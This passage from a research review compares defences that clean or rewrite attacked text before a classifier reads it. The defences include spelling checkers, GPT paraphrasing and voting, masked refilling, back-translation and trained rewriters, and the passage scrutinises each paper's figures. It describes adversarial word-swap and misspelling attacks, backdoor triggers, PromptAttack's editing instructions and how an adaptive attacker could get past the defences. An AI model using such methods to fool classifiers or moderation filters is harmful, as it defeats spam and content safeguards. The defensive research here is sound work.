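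These figures depend on how much change in meaning the raters allow. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small language model to rate texts from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). For TextFooler attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews, the success rate fell from 93.9% to 50.3% when only texts scoring at least 2 counted, and to 16.0% when only those scoring at least 3 did. A low score doesn't always mean that the correct label has changed. Replacing "sharp, smart satire" with "sharp, impertinent irony" scored 2, though many readers would still consider the review favourable. The attacks mostly replaced words, so the results are limited evidence about inserted ones such as "not".

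Morris and colleagues asked readers whether attacked texts kept their original meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts scored an average of 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and also found that the changes altered how people understood the texts.

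Invalid examples make a corrector's test results hard to interpret. If an attack changes "best" to "worst" and the corrector leaves "worst" in place, the result counts as a failure, even though the corrector preserved the meaning of the text it received. If the corrector restores "best", the result counts as a success, even if it only guessed or the prompt revealed the label.

Sometimes the rest of the text justifies such a change. TextFooler replaced "greatest" with "worst" in one review, so that it began "This is the worst movie ever", but the review goes on to urge people who have dismissed the film to "give it a second try". A corrector could reasonably infer from this that the first sentence originally contained praise, but it would have no such clue in a one-sentence review.

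## Measured protection for trained classifiers

Researchers have measured fairly thoroughly how well spelling checkers and paraphrasing language models protect trained classifiers such as BERT. There is little evidence about grammar correction, which lies between the two.

### Spelling and grammar correction

Garlapati and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Gramformer and TextBlob to correct the text. They report success against DeepWordBug and TextBugger, but their abstract does not give accuracy for each attack and dataset, and it reports results only for the two tools combined. TextBlob alone could account for much of the effect, because DeepWordBug's changes are misspellings. The test is weak evidence about attacks that rely entirely on word swaps, such as TextFooler, because neither of the attacks tested does.

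*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* reports an older experiment that used a spelling checker without a grammar tool. The researchers ran DeepWordBug's output through a Python package called autocorrect before it reached a classifier with four labels. The classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, and it labelled 88.45% of unattacked texts correctly.

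| Change to each selected word | Accuracy under attack | With the spelling checker |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One letter replaced | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters replaced | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Deleting a letter removes information, whereas inserting one keeps all of the word's original letters. With two letters missing, the checker often had too little information to recover the word, and accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The attacker hardly needed the second edit to fool the undefended classifier, but it helped the attack get past the checker.

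*TextBugger* reports a similar test on commercial services, using a Microsoft spelling checker that also takes the surrounding words into account. After correction, the paper's attack, also named TextBugger, still succeeded 35.6% of the time against Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, compared with 16.5% for the DeepWordBug attack. TextBugger can replace whole words as well as misspell them, and the checker rarely reversed those replacements.

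No published test appears to have used a general-purpose language model, told only to correct grammar, to clean up BERT's input and then attacked the classifier with word swaps. People who design word-level attacks have an obvious reason to try this, but recent papers test other defences. Sultana and colleagues used filters that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which presents an attack that sends no queries to its target, divides existing defences into adversarial training and detection, and tests a detector. In its comparison, older attacks often broke the grammar (one changed the name "frevert" to "frucg"), while Q-FAKER's texts stayed fluent and grammatical, so a grammar corrector would have less to correct in them.

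A few studies come close to the missing test. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* prompts its corrector only to make corrections, but the attack uses look-alike and reordered characters, and the defended system is itself a language model. *BitAbuse* (2025) covers phishing messages written with look-alike characters. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, restored them less accurately than a spelling checker, and a small character-level BERT model did better than either. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o mini scored lower because it generates a new text, while the measure compares words position by position. A shifted word might not affect a classifier, so a low restoration score doesn't necessarily mean poor protection.

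In *ZDDR*, Chen, He and Wu (2024) detect attacked texts by combining a language model's judgement of grammar with the probability that a model assigns to the text. They then prompt the language model to rephrase the flagged texts. They report that classification improved by 45% compared with the attacked inputs. An accuracy of 20% would rise to 29% if that improvement is relative, or to 65% if it is in percentage points.

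The recent system closest in purpose is LLMAD, from *Large Language Model Text Adversarial Defense Method Based on Disturbance Detection* (2025). A small network estimates how likely each word is to be wrong and forwards only suspicious texts to ChatGLM3-6B, an open language model, for correction. The researchers report that LLMAD improved accuracy by an average of 66.8% over undefended classifiers and 13.4% over earlier methods. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B on the output of three attack programs and on two collections of essays with annotators' corrections. Some of the protection probably comes from training on attacks, so a model given a grammar prompt without this fine-tuning would not have that advantage.

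### Paraphrasing with the answer in the prompt

There are many more figures for paraphrasing, although some of the highest come from a prompt that nobody could deploy. Moraffah and colleagues used TextFooler to attack film reviews from IMDb and news items from AG News, then had the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 rewrite the altered texts. The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, which Facebook made by improving BERT's training. The researchers set K, the number of synonyms TextFooler considers for each word, first to 12 and then to 50.

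The table shows the accuracy that Moraffah and colleagues report. "With labels" means the prompt to GPT-3.5 included both the classifier's wrong answer and the correct one.

| Dataset and system | No attack | K = 12 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BERT undefended | 94.1% | 20.4% | 2.8% |
| IMDb, BERT, GPT-3.5 with labels | 94.54% | 79.34% | 73.52% |
| IMDb, RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 with labels | 95.06% | 78.9% | 76.16% |
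| AG News, BERT undefended | 92.0% | 32.8% | 19.4% |
| AG News, BERT, GPT-3.5 with labels | 95.12% | 83.58% | 81.3% |
| AG News, RoBERTa, GPT-3.5 with labels | 94.76% | 82.84% | 81.4% |

For BERT on AG News, the reported accuracies under attack, 19.4% without the defence and 81.3% with it, come from different classifiers. Moraffah and colleagues copied the undefended results from a 2022 paper by Li, Song and Qiu, whose BERT scored 92.0% on unattacked news items, while Moraffah and colleagues' own BERT scored 95.12%. A classifier that is more accurate on unattacked text may also respond differently to attack, so the gain of 62 percentage points is only approximate. The difference in accuracy on unattacked items is too small to account for most of that gain.

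The "no attack" column can also be misleading. For the GPT-3.5 rows, it appears to give the accuracy of the classifier alone, since the paper elsewhere reports the same 95.12% as BERT's original accuracy. A deployed corrector would also rewrite unattacked texts, and the column doesn't show how many correct labels would become wrong as a result. The main prompt couldn't be used in its normal form to measure this, because it has a space for the misclassified label and most unattacked texts don't have one.

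Even when the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label, between 21% and 26% of the IMDb reviews still received the wrong one. The prompt also required the model to keep the meaning of the altered sentence, which may have stopped it from simply writing a text to match the label.

But the label may explain why a stronger attack made so little difference. When K rose from 12 to 50 on AG News, accuracy with BERT fell by only 2.3 points. In the copied results, accuracy under purification with a masked language model, which hides words and refills them, fell from 61.5% to 34.9%. A corrector given the label depends less on the text, so further damage to the text should affect it less than a corrector that has to infer the meaning. Differences between GPT-3.5 and the older method could also contribute.

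Moraffah and colleagues then compared three prompts on AG News, using BERT and apparently the attack with K = 50.

| Prompt | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, with both labels | 81.3% |
| Same prompt without the instruction to aim for the correct label | 78% |
| Plain request to paraphrase | 52.7% |

The 78% would apply when the label is unknown only if the prompt no longer stated either label. The written description mentions removing the instruction about the correct label, but not the two lines that stated the labels. If both lines stayed, the 78% has the same flaw as the 81.3%.

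The plain paraphrase prompt contains the altered sentence, a request to paraphrase it and a format for the reply. A spam filter or a news site could supply all three for every incoming text, so 52.7% is the figure in this experiment closest to real use. It is still considerably better than 19.4%, though the same caution about different classifiers applies. Arizona State University, where Moraffah and colleagues developed the method, offers it for licensing and lists spam detection and content moderation among its uses. However, a customer in either field would not have the correct label to put in the prompt.

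A better prompt without labels might do better than 52.7%. Besides the labels, the full prompt includes a list of the possible topics and a warning that the sentence has been attacked. A real system could legitimately supply the topic list, and it could also supply the warning, with some risk of false alarms. Nobody has measured how much of the 28.6-point gap between the two prompts comes from the labels and how much from the topic list and warning.

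The percentages may also cover only some of the test texts. The method section describes collecting texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. If the researchers computed accuracy on those texts alone, 52.7% is a mitigation rate, and accuracy over the full test set would be somewhat higher.

The paper's headline claim is an average improvement of over 65%. That figure comes from prompts that included the answer, and it matches the K = 50 rows, where the gains average 67 points. The average gain across all eight results in the table is about 61 points.

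### Paraphrasing without the answer

Some earlier experiments produced much higher figures without any labels in the prompt. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Text Laundering*, had ChatGPT paraphrase the input before BERT or RoBERTa classified it. They appended "The above can be paraphrased into" to each text and did not mention attacks, topics or sentiment. The temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses its words, was 0.8.

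The attacks were TextFooler, DeepWordBug and TextBugger. The news items came from AG News, and short extracts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, came from SST-2 and MR. Each table cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first without the paraphrase and then with it.

| Classifier and dataset | Unattacked | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.18 → 92.89 | 19.86 → 83.25 | 37.41 → 87.82 | 46.90 → 89.80 |
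| BERT, SST-2 | 92.43 → 91.88 | 4.47 → 77.16 | 16.74 → 85.28 | 29.13 → 87.18 |
| BERT, MR | 83.70 → 86.29 | 9.60 → 73.98 | 18.80 → 82.90 | 30.80 → 84.38 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.68 → 90.36 | 14.54 → 81.03 | 40.82 → 89.80 | 45.40 → 88.54 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.04 → 95.43 | 4.70 → 72.59 | 16.97 → 93.85 | 36.70 → 85.20 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 88.40 → 90.31 | 5.70 → 73.47 | 16.70 → 84.92 | 29.80 → 85.64 |

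Word swaps were the hardest to undo. After paraphrasing, accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler, which swaps words, was 9 to 23 points below accuracy on unattacked texts. For DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the gap was 7 points or less. ChatGPT can usually tell what a misspelt word was meant to be, but when it paraphrases a wrong synonym, it may carry the wrong sense into the new sentence.

Correction with ChatGPT still restored most of the labels lost to TextFooler, which is surprising because TextFooler often damages a text's meaning. Zhou and colleagues' raters judged fewer than a fifth of its successful attacks faithful to the original. Evidently a text can change too much for a careful reader to consider it faithful and still contain enough of its original topic or opinion for ChatGPT and BERT together to recover the label.

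The 83.25% is hard to reconcile with the 52.7% that Moraffah and colleagues found. Both teams attacked BERT on AG News with TextFooler, and accuracy without a defence was almost the same, at 19.86% and 19.4%. Both asked an OpenAI chat model from 2023 for a plain paraphrase. The two figures may count different texts, but that would explain at most part of the gap. Even if 52.7% is the share of changed labels that paraphrasing restored, ChatGPT restored about 85% in the other experiment, assuming the paraphrase broke no labels that had survived the attack. The prompts and reply formats also differed, but neither difference obviously explains a gap of 30 points. Until someone repeats the two experiments side by side, the protection that plain paraphrasing gives this classifier is uncertain by about 30 points.

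The numbers in *Text Laundering* are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The undefended SST-2 accuracies are whole-number fractions of 872, the size of the dataset's validation set, while the defended accuracies on unattacked text are consistent with samples of 196 or 197. The "before" and "after" figures therefore seem to come from different sets of texts. With a sample that small, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 5 to 6 points. The gains under attack far exceed that margin, but the small improvements on unattacked reviews, such as the rise from 94.04% to 95.43%, are well within it.

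Jiang and colleagues acknowledge practical drawbacks to sending every text to ChatGPT. Some customers cannot share their data with an outside company, and ChatGPT's content rules sometimes led it to refuse a text. Refusals would be a particular problem for a hate-speech filter, because the texts it is meant to catch are the most likely to be refused.

To avoid these problems, they trained GPT-2, a small model that runs locally, to imitate ChatGPT's paraphrases of 10,000 sentences collected from the internet. With GPT-2 as the corrector, accuracy under attack ranged from 57% to 82% across the 18 combinations of attack, dataset and classifier. Accuracy on unattacked text fell by 2.4 to 8.8 points. This corrector needs training, but only on paraphrases, not on adversarial examples.

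### Three rewrites and a vote

A single paraphrase may keep the misleading word or lose an important one. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text in three ways, ran the classifier on all three versions, and used the most common label. There is always a majority when the classifier has only two labels, but on AG News, which has four topics, all three versions can get different labels. In that case the researchers recommend using the label of the summarised version, which did best in their experiments.

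None of the three instructions asks for corrections.

- The paraphrase prompt asks GPT-4o to keep the core meaning while removing distinctive style, rhetorical flourishes and complicated syntax. It also forbids adding or omitting information.
- The summary prompt asks for the main idea and critical details of each sentence, without anything redundant.
- The back-translation prompt asks the model to translate each sentence into another language and then back into English. All of this happens within one request, and only the final English comes back, so there is no check that GPT-4o really produced an intermediate translation.

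Each prompt contains a batch of sentences separated by ">>>". The researchers chose the prompts' wording by trial and error, based on its effect on clean and attacked samples. Prompts chosen this way may work better against the tested attacks than against new ones.

The researchers tested three attacks that also appeared in the 2023 experiments (DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler) and added the word-level attack PWWS. The table gives percentage accuracy for the two pairs of classifier and dataset that the paper reports in detail. The GPT-2 columns show a local version, for which the researchers trained three small models to imitate GPT-4o's three kinds of rewriting.

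| Attack | BERT, SST-2: none | GPT-4o | GPT-2 | RoBERTa, AG News: none | GPT-4o | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.70 | 92.06 | 88.81 | 94.58 | 92.42 | 88.81 |
| DeepWordBug | 15.52 | 89.53 | 85.92 | 32.85 | 87.36 | 78.34 |
| TextBugger | 27.44 | 88.81 | 80.14 | 42.96 | 88.09 | 84.12 |
| PWWS | 12.27 | 81.95 | 76.53 | 41.52 | 90.25 | 86.28 |
| TextFooler | 4.69 | 79.06 | 74.01 | 17.33 | 86.28 | 81.95 |

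(A caption in the paper assigns the left half of these figures to RoBERTa on AG News, but the main text and the appendix assign them to BERT on SST-2.)

The researchers present the rise from 91.70% to 92.06% on unattacked reviews as a sign that rewriting can improve a classifier. The table's percentages all fit a test set of 277 texts, which would make the improvement one review. On the unattacked news items, the classifier lost six correct labels. The gains under attack are much too large to be sampling error, since even the smallest with GPT-4o, for TextBugger on AG News, is 125 texts.

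On SST-2, as in *Text Laundering*, accuracy after correction was lower under the two word-level attacks than under the two character-level attacks. This was not the case on AG News, where accuracy under PWWS came within about 2 points of accuracy on unattacked text. Text length may explain the difference. A news item about a football match usually contains several words that point to sport, so the topic can stay clear even if a paraphrase obscures one of them, whereas a review of a few words may express its whole opinion in a single adjective.

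It is less clear how much the vote adds. On AG News with RoBERTa, each kind of rewriting alone brought accuracy under attack back to over 75%, and Jiang and colleagues credit the vote mainly with making results more stable across datasets and attacks. Voting also requires three rewrites and three classifications per text instead of one of each. Because one model writes all three versions, they may share the same mistake. If GPT-4o reads "baffling" literally in the summary, it is likely to do so in the paraphrase too.

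Both papers also tested backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier assigns a chosen label whenever a certain trigger appears. On SST-2, GPT-4o and the vote cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12.27% when the trigger was the meaningless string "cf", and from 100% to 13.72% when it was the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". A grammar corrector would probably have left that sentence in, because it has no spelling errors and no serious grammatical errors. Stylistic triggers were harder to remove. When the attacker rewrote texts as poetry, the attack on AG News still succeeded 50.18% of the time, down from 92.06%, even though the paraphrase prompt explicitly asks GPT-4o to remove distinctive style.

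The two papers come from the same group at Zhejiang University and share a first and a last author, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be. The datasets are a further weakness, which also affects Moraffah and colleagues' experiment. IMDb, AG News, SST-2 and MR had been public for years before OpenAI trained these models, so the models have probably seen many of the original texts. A model that has memorised a review can use that memory to restore its wording, which it could not do for a newly written post.

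Every attack in these experiments targeted the classifier alone, without adapting to the defence. In *Text Laundering*, the attacker may know everything about the classifier, including its weights and training data, but has no control over the paraphraser. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe their framework as resilient against adaptive attacks, but they did not run one. To test that claim, an attacker would send each candidate wording through GPT-4o, check the label chosen by the vote, and keep only word swaps that survive all three rewrites. TextFooler's search would need little modification, but each query would require three calls to GPT-4o, and because the rewrites vary randomly, the attacker would have to try promising candidates more than once.

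## Masked refilling, back-translation and trained rewriters compared

GPT-4o and ChatGPT rewrite a text when prompted. Other methods rebuild the text without instructions, by masking some words and having a model fill them in, by translating the text into another language and back, or by training a model on attacked texts and their originals. These methods use much smaller models, but most need some training.

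### Hiding words and guessing them

Some defences for image classifiers add random noise to a picture and have another model remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's changes. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted this to text by hiding words instead of adding noise. Few researchers have followed them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's (2026) survey of fifty papers, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, includes only three defences that protect text classifiers by adding and removing noise.

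Masked refilling relies on a masked language model, such as BERT, which predicts hidden words from the words around them.

1. Make N copies of the incoming text. Li and colleagues use 10.
2. In each copy, replace randomly chosen words with a mask, a marker for a missing word, and insert a few extra masks between words.
3. Have the masked language model fill in every mask.
4. Classify all the refilled copies, average their scores for each label, and return the label with the highest average.

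The positions of the attacker's changes are unknown, so the program hides words at random. If it hides 30% of the words in each of 10 copies, a given swapped word has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of being hidden at least once. But on average only 3 of the copies hide it, and the chance that a majority do is below 5%. If the label depended on that word alone and each copy had one vote, the attack would nearly always succeed.

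Averaging the scores can recover the correct label. If the correct label scores 0.45 in the 7 copies that keep the swapped word and 0.90 in the 3 that hide it, the average is 0.585, which is enough for the classifier to choose it when there are two labels. Masking is also more likely to disrupt an attack that needs several swaps at once. With three swapped words, about 66% of copies hide at least one of them. But BERT may replace a hidden word with one that has the opposite meaning.

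Li and colleagues tested several versions on 100 film reviews from IMDb. The attacks were TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which takes its substitutes from BERT, with 12 candidates per word. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Version | Unattacked | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, no defence | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard BERT refills one copy | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Standard BERT refills several copies | 94 | 72 | 60 |
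| One model trained to refill and classify | 95 | 76 | 67 |
| The same, with adversarial training | 93 | 86 | 77 |

Only the versions that use standard BERT as the refiller need no training. The paper's main results come from the version in the last row, which requires retraining the classifier. On a larger set of reviews, that version scored 81.5% against TextFooler with 12 candidates per word and 51.0% with 50. The training-free version's 72% comes from only 100 reviews, so it has a margin of error of about 9 points, but its advantage over a single copy is far larger.

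Masked refilling can restore the correct label even when the text remains garbled. In one example, TextFooler had to alter a review so heavily that it included "general sense to knows that oils can not last endless". The refilled copies kept most of the errors and added new ones, such as changing "powerboards" to "skateboards", but the classifier still labelled the review correctly.

### MaskPure and what the attacker sees

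*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) trains only the refiller, on ordinary text from each dataset, and leaves the classifier unchanged. It makes 11 copies of the input and hides 30% of the words in each. The paper compares three ways of combining the results, which produce different scores. If the classifier labels 8 of the 11 copies "sport", the vote-share rule gives "sport" a score of 8/11, while the winner-takes-all rule gives it 1 and every other label 0. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 news items from AG News.

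| Rule | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1% | 29.5% | 16.5% |
| Average score | 68.9% | 63.9% | 53.5% |
| Vote share | 79.2% | 76.3% | 69.3% |
| Winner takes all | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.0% |

Ties aside, the two voting rules always choose the same label from the same set of copies. The gap between 69.3% and 84.0% must therefore come from hiding changes in the correct label's score, which guide TextFooler's search, rather than from better repairs. Under winner-takes-all, that score stays at 1 until the majority changes, so the attacker can't tell which swaps are helping. Gietz and Kalita acknowledge that voting misleads this kind of search and call for attacks that can cope with it. Nobody has yet run such an attack on masked refilling.

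The average-score rule allows a fairer comparison with Li and colleagues, who also averaged. With 12 candidates per word, MaskPure scored 63.9% on AG News, compared with 61.5% for their method, and 73% on IMDb, compared with 81.5%. MaskPure achieved these scores without adversarial training, but its IMDb score comes from only 100 reviews.

Random masking can also provide a mathematical guarantee, which a single prompted rewrite can't. A copy that hides all the changed words is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, so it gets the same label. Let p be the probability that a random copy of the original gets the correct label. For a text of j words, of which k stay visible, the probability that at least one of d changed words stays visible is

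Δ = 1 − C(j − d, k) / C(j, k),

where C(j, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from j. Changing d words can lower p by at most βΔ, where β is the probability of a correct label when at least one of those positions is visible. The label is safe as long as p − βΔ is above 0.5.

This difference is the probability that a copy has every changed word masked and is labelled correctly. With 30% masking and one changed word, it can't exceed 0.3, so a guarantee requires masking more than half the text. But Gietz and Kalita report that a typical AG News item is certified against one changed word at 30% masking and two at 60%, which is more than their formula allows.

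A prompted language model can also do the refilling. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) proposes this because training a classifier or a separate refiller takes substantial resources and often requires access to the model's weights. A later version, *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024), found that filling the gaps works best when few words are hidden. When many are hidden, as strong guarantees require, the model's guesses can change the meaning, and deleting the masks works better.

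Prompting also causes problems that BERT doesn't have. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that with early prompts, the model changed words that were not masked or refused to restore text it judged inappropriate. The prompt had to specify that the task was to recover the text, not to answer or judge it, and that each mask stood for exactly one word.

### Translating there and back

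Back-translation rewords the whole text, as paraphrasing does, but uses ordinary translation software. Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, tested it on film reviews that six attacks had altered to fool BERT. On average, over 66% of the altered reviews no longer fooled BERT after translation into at least one of Spanish, German and French and back.

This overstates the protection, because a deployed system wouldn't know which of the three translations to trust. With a single language, about half of TextFooler's altered texts still fooled the classifier, even though translation disrupted that attack the most. An attacker who includes the translation step in the search can also find texts that still fool the classifier after translation.

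Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TextShelter*, put two repair steps before the translation.

- The look-alike module checks each character against a list of standard letters, digits and punctuation. It replaces any other character with the standard one it resembles, using a dictionary built by comparing small images of the characters.
- The spelling module extends the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues with information about the surrounding words. The researchers trained it on about two million word pairs, many with artificial typos.
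- The back-translation module translates the text into Chinese and back into English once.

The order matters because a translator can usually handle a near-synonym but may mistranslate a misspelt word. The next table shows how much each module contributed when an LSTM classified short film reviews from SST-2 under an attack that combined misspellings, look-alike characters and synonym swaps.

| Modules in use | Unattacked | Attacked |
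|---|---|---|
| None | 83.20% | 39.70% |
| Look-alikes | 83.20% | 40.12% |
| Spelling | 80.51% | 49.88% |
| Back-translation | 83.96% | 59.37% |
| Spelling and back-translation | 81.65% | 73.35% |
| All three | 81.65% | 75.23% |

Spelling correction alone added 10 points and back-translation alone added 20, but together they added 34. Correcting the misspellings evidently gave the translator better input. The look-alike module added little, though it would matter more against an attack that used only look-alikes. A prompted corrector can attempt all three repairs in one pass, but the developer can't test or replace each part separately.

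The choice of language for back-translation makes a small difference. On attacked news items, accuracy was 58.9% with Italian, 57.2% with Chinese and 55.4% with Japanese, compared with 28.2% without the defence. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to grammar, since Italian's is the closest of the three to English.

TextShelter did worse with BERT than with the older networks in most of its tests. Under the mixed attack on IMDb, accuracy reached 73.5% with the LSTM but 50.9% with BERT. The BERT figure is more relevant for comparing TextShelter with the other methods, because most of their tests also used BERT.

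### Learning to reverse an attack

Gupta and colleagues built the rewriter ATINTER by training T5 to turn attacked text back into the original. To make the training data, they ran TextFooler, which changes one word at a time, on a classifier's training texts and paired every intermediate version with its original. They also paired each original with itself, to teach the model to leave ordinary text alone.

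On SST-2, ATINTER raised BERT's reported accuracy under TextFooler from 4.8% to 24.0%. ADFAR, the best earlier defence in the comparison, reached 19.5%. About three-quarters of TextFooler's attacks still succeeded against ATINTER. On unaltered text, ATINTER lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 92.0%, while ADFAR lowered it to 89.9%. ATINTER helped somewhat against DeepWordBug, which wasn't in its training data (18.6% to 25.3%), but hardly at all against the BERT-based attack BAE (33.9% to 34.2%).

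On AG News, a rewriter trained on that dataset raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.2% to 73.0%. The rewriter trained on film reviews raised it only to 30.8%. A rewriter can therefore protect a classifier for a different task without retraining, but much less effectively. A prompted model has its clearest advantage here, since moving it to a new task requires at most a new prompt.

Larger rewriters did better. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, accuracy rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Accuracy without a defence was 20.4%. General-purpose language models are even larger, which may explain part of their success.

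Jiang and colleagues compared ATINTER with a vote over three GPT-4o rewrites. Across four attacks, ATINTER scored 24–42% on SST-2 and 44–74% on AG News, while GPT-4o scored 79–90% and 86–90%. The comparison may be unfair. Seven of ATINTER's eight scores are within about two points of those that Gupta and colleagues reported from tests in which the attacks could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit. Attacks prepared against the classifier alone should be easier to correct, so either ATINTER gains nothing from the easier test or it faced a harder test than GPT-4o did.

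If the comparison was fair, what a rewriter learns to do may matter as much as its size. The GPT-2 models that Jiang and colleagues trained to imitate GPT-4o scored 74–86% on the same SST-2 attacks. They had learned to reword everything, whereas ATINTER had learned to copy any text that looked normal and so may have left many of the attacker's words in place. But rewording everything also lowered accuracy on clean SST-2 text by 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 for ATINTER.

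### What each method needs

In the table, "classifier only" means the attacker prepared the texts without the defence, and "whole system" means the attacker could query the defence and classifier together.

| Method | Extra training | Model runs per text | Access to the classifier | Attack tested against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted paraphrase | None | 1 rewrite, 1 classification | Labels | Classifier only |
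| Three GPT-4o rewrites and a vote | None | 3 rewrites, 3 classifications | Labels | Classifier only |
| Masked refilling, standard BERT | None | 10 refills, 10 classifications | Scores | Whole system |
| Masked refilling, best version | Refiller and classifier | 10 refills, 10 classifications | Weights | Whole system |
| MaskPure | Refiller, for each dataset | 11 refills, 11 classifications | Labels, if voting | Whole system |
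| TextShelter | Spelling module | 1 spelling pass, 2 translations, 1 classification | Labels | Classifier only |
| ATINTER | Rewriter, on attacked texts | 1 rewrite, 1 classification | Scores, to create the training attacks | Whole system |

Prompted correctors need neither training nor the classifier's scores, but they depend on much larger models.

The last column is the main reason not to rank these methods by their published accuracies. For example, Moraffah and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's figures with those for masked refilling, but GPT-3.5 rewrote finished attacks, while TextFooler could search for ways around the refilling. Li, Xu and colleagues complained in *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) that nobody had systematically compared defences under the same attack setting, and most evaluations of prompted correctors since then have the same problem.

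Even tests that use the same attack, TextFooler, can give very different results. Raising the number of candidates per word from 12 to 50 lowered the score of the best version of masked refilling on IMDb by about 30 points. The dataset matters as much, since ATINTER scored 24.0% on short reviews and 73.0% on longer news items. The denominators differ too, because Gupta and colleagues define accuracy under attack as 100% minus the attack success rate, which leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Counting all the texts would lower ATINTER's 24.0% on SST-2 to about 22%.

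## Measured protection when the classifier is itself a language model

A corrector can help BERT because a large language model can interpret damaged text that BERT can't. If the classifier is also a large language model, it may be able to interpret that text without help. GPT-4 recovered between two-thirds and three-quarters of damaged words even without a surrounding sentence, so a classifier as capable as GPT-4 probably reads "terrbile" as "terrible". A separate corrector is worth adding only if it reduces the classifier's mistakes.

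### PromptAttack

The most detailed test of such a corrector uses PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An LLM can Fool Itself*. This attack prompts the language model under attack to write the adversarial text, so it doesn't need the classifier's scores, which TextFooler uses to choose its substitutes. The prompt contains the original text, its correct label, one of nine editing instructions, and a request for a new sentence that has the same meaning but should get a different label.

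| Level | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Character | Misspell up to two words; change up to two letters; add up to two characters at the end |
| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms; delete up to two words that add no meaning; add up to two neutral words |
| Sentence | Append a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3"; paraphrase; change the syntax |

A filter then checks what share of the words changed and how similar the two texts are in meaning. If the new text fails either check, the program returns the original, so the attack fails.

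Xu and colleagues also strengthened the attack in two ways. The few-shot version adds five worked examples to the prompt, and the ensemble version tries all nine instructions and succeeds if any of the resulting texts fools the model. With both additions, the attack fooled GPT-3.5 on 75.23% of SST-2 film reviews, compared with 33.04% for AdvGLUE, an older collection of texts prepared against BERT-type models. Some successful edits were as small as adding ":)" or changing "really bad movies" to "really sad movies". They attacked only GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Llama 2, so these rates may not hold for current models.

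### LLAMOS

Lin and colleagues call their corrector LLAMOS. Besides describing the task and warning of possible attacks, its prompt tells the model what to do with an attacked sentence: "modify the sentence so that it is classified as the correct label". The model has to work out that label for itself. Six rules follow:

1. Change as few characters as possible.
2. Correct clear spelling errors.
3. Remove redundant symbols.
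4. Replace, delete, add or reorder words if necessary.
5. Improve the structure to make the text easier to read.
6. Make sure the sentence is coherent and logical.

None of the rules mentions grammar, and the request for better structure conflicts with the limit on changes. A model that follows the limit strictly would do little more than fix typos, while one that emphasises readability could paraphrase almost anything.

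The researchers tested LLAMOS with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on SST-2 and five other tasks. RTE and the two MNLI tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, and QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The table shows the ensemble attack's success rates in per cent, with and without the worked examples.

| Task | Ensemble: no corrector | LLAMOS | Few-shot ensemble: no corrector | LLAMOS |
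|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00 | 23.77 | 75.23 | 48.94 |
| RTE | 34.30 | 8.91 | 36.12 | 9.58 |
| QQP | 37.03 | 16.11 | 39.61 | 16.49 |
| QNLI | 40.39 | 11.69 | 49.00 | 14.33 |
| MNLI (sources unlike the training data) | 43.51 | 5.65 | 44.10 | 7.73 |
| MNLI (same sources) | 44.00 | 17.66 | 45.97 | 19.05 |
| Average stated in the paper | 42.25 | 13.22 | 48.81 | 19.42 |
| Average of the six rows | 42.54 | 13.97 | 48.34 | 19.35 |

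The errors in the stated averages are all below one percentage point and hardly matter. More seriously, the columns with and without LLAMOS seem to measure different things.

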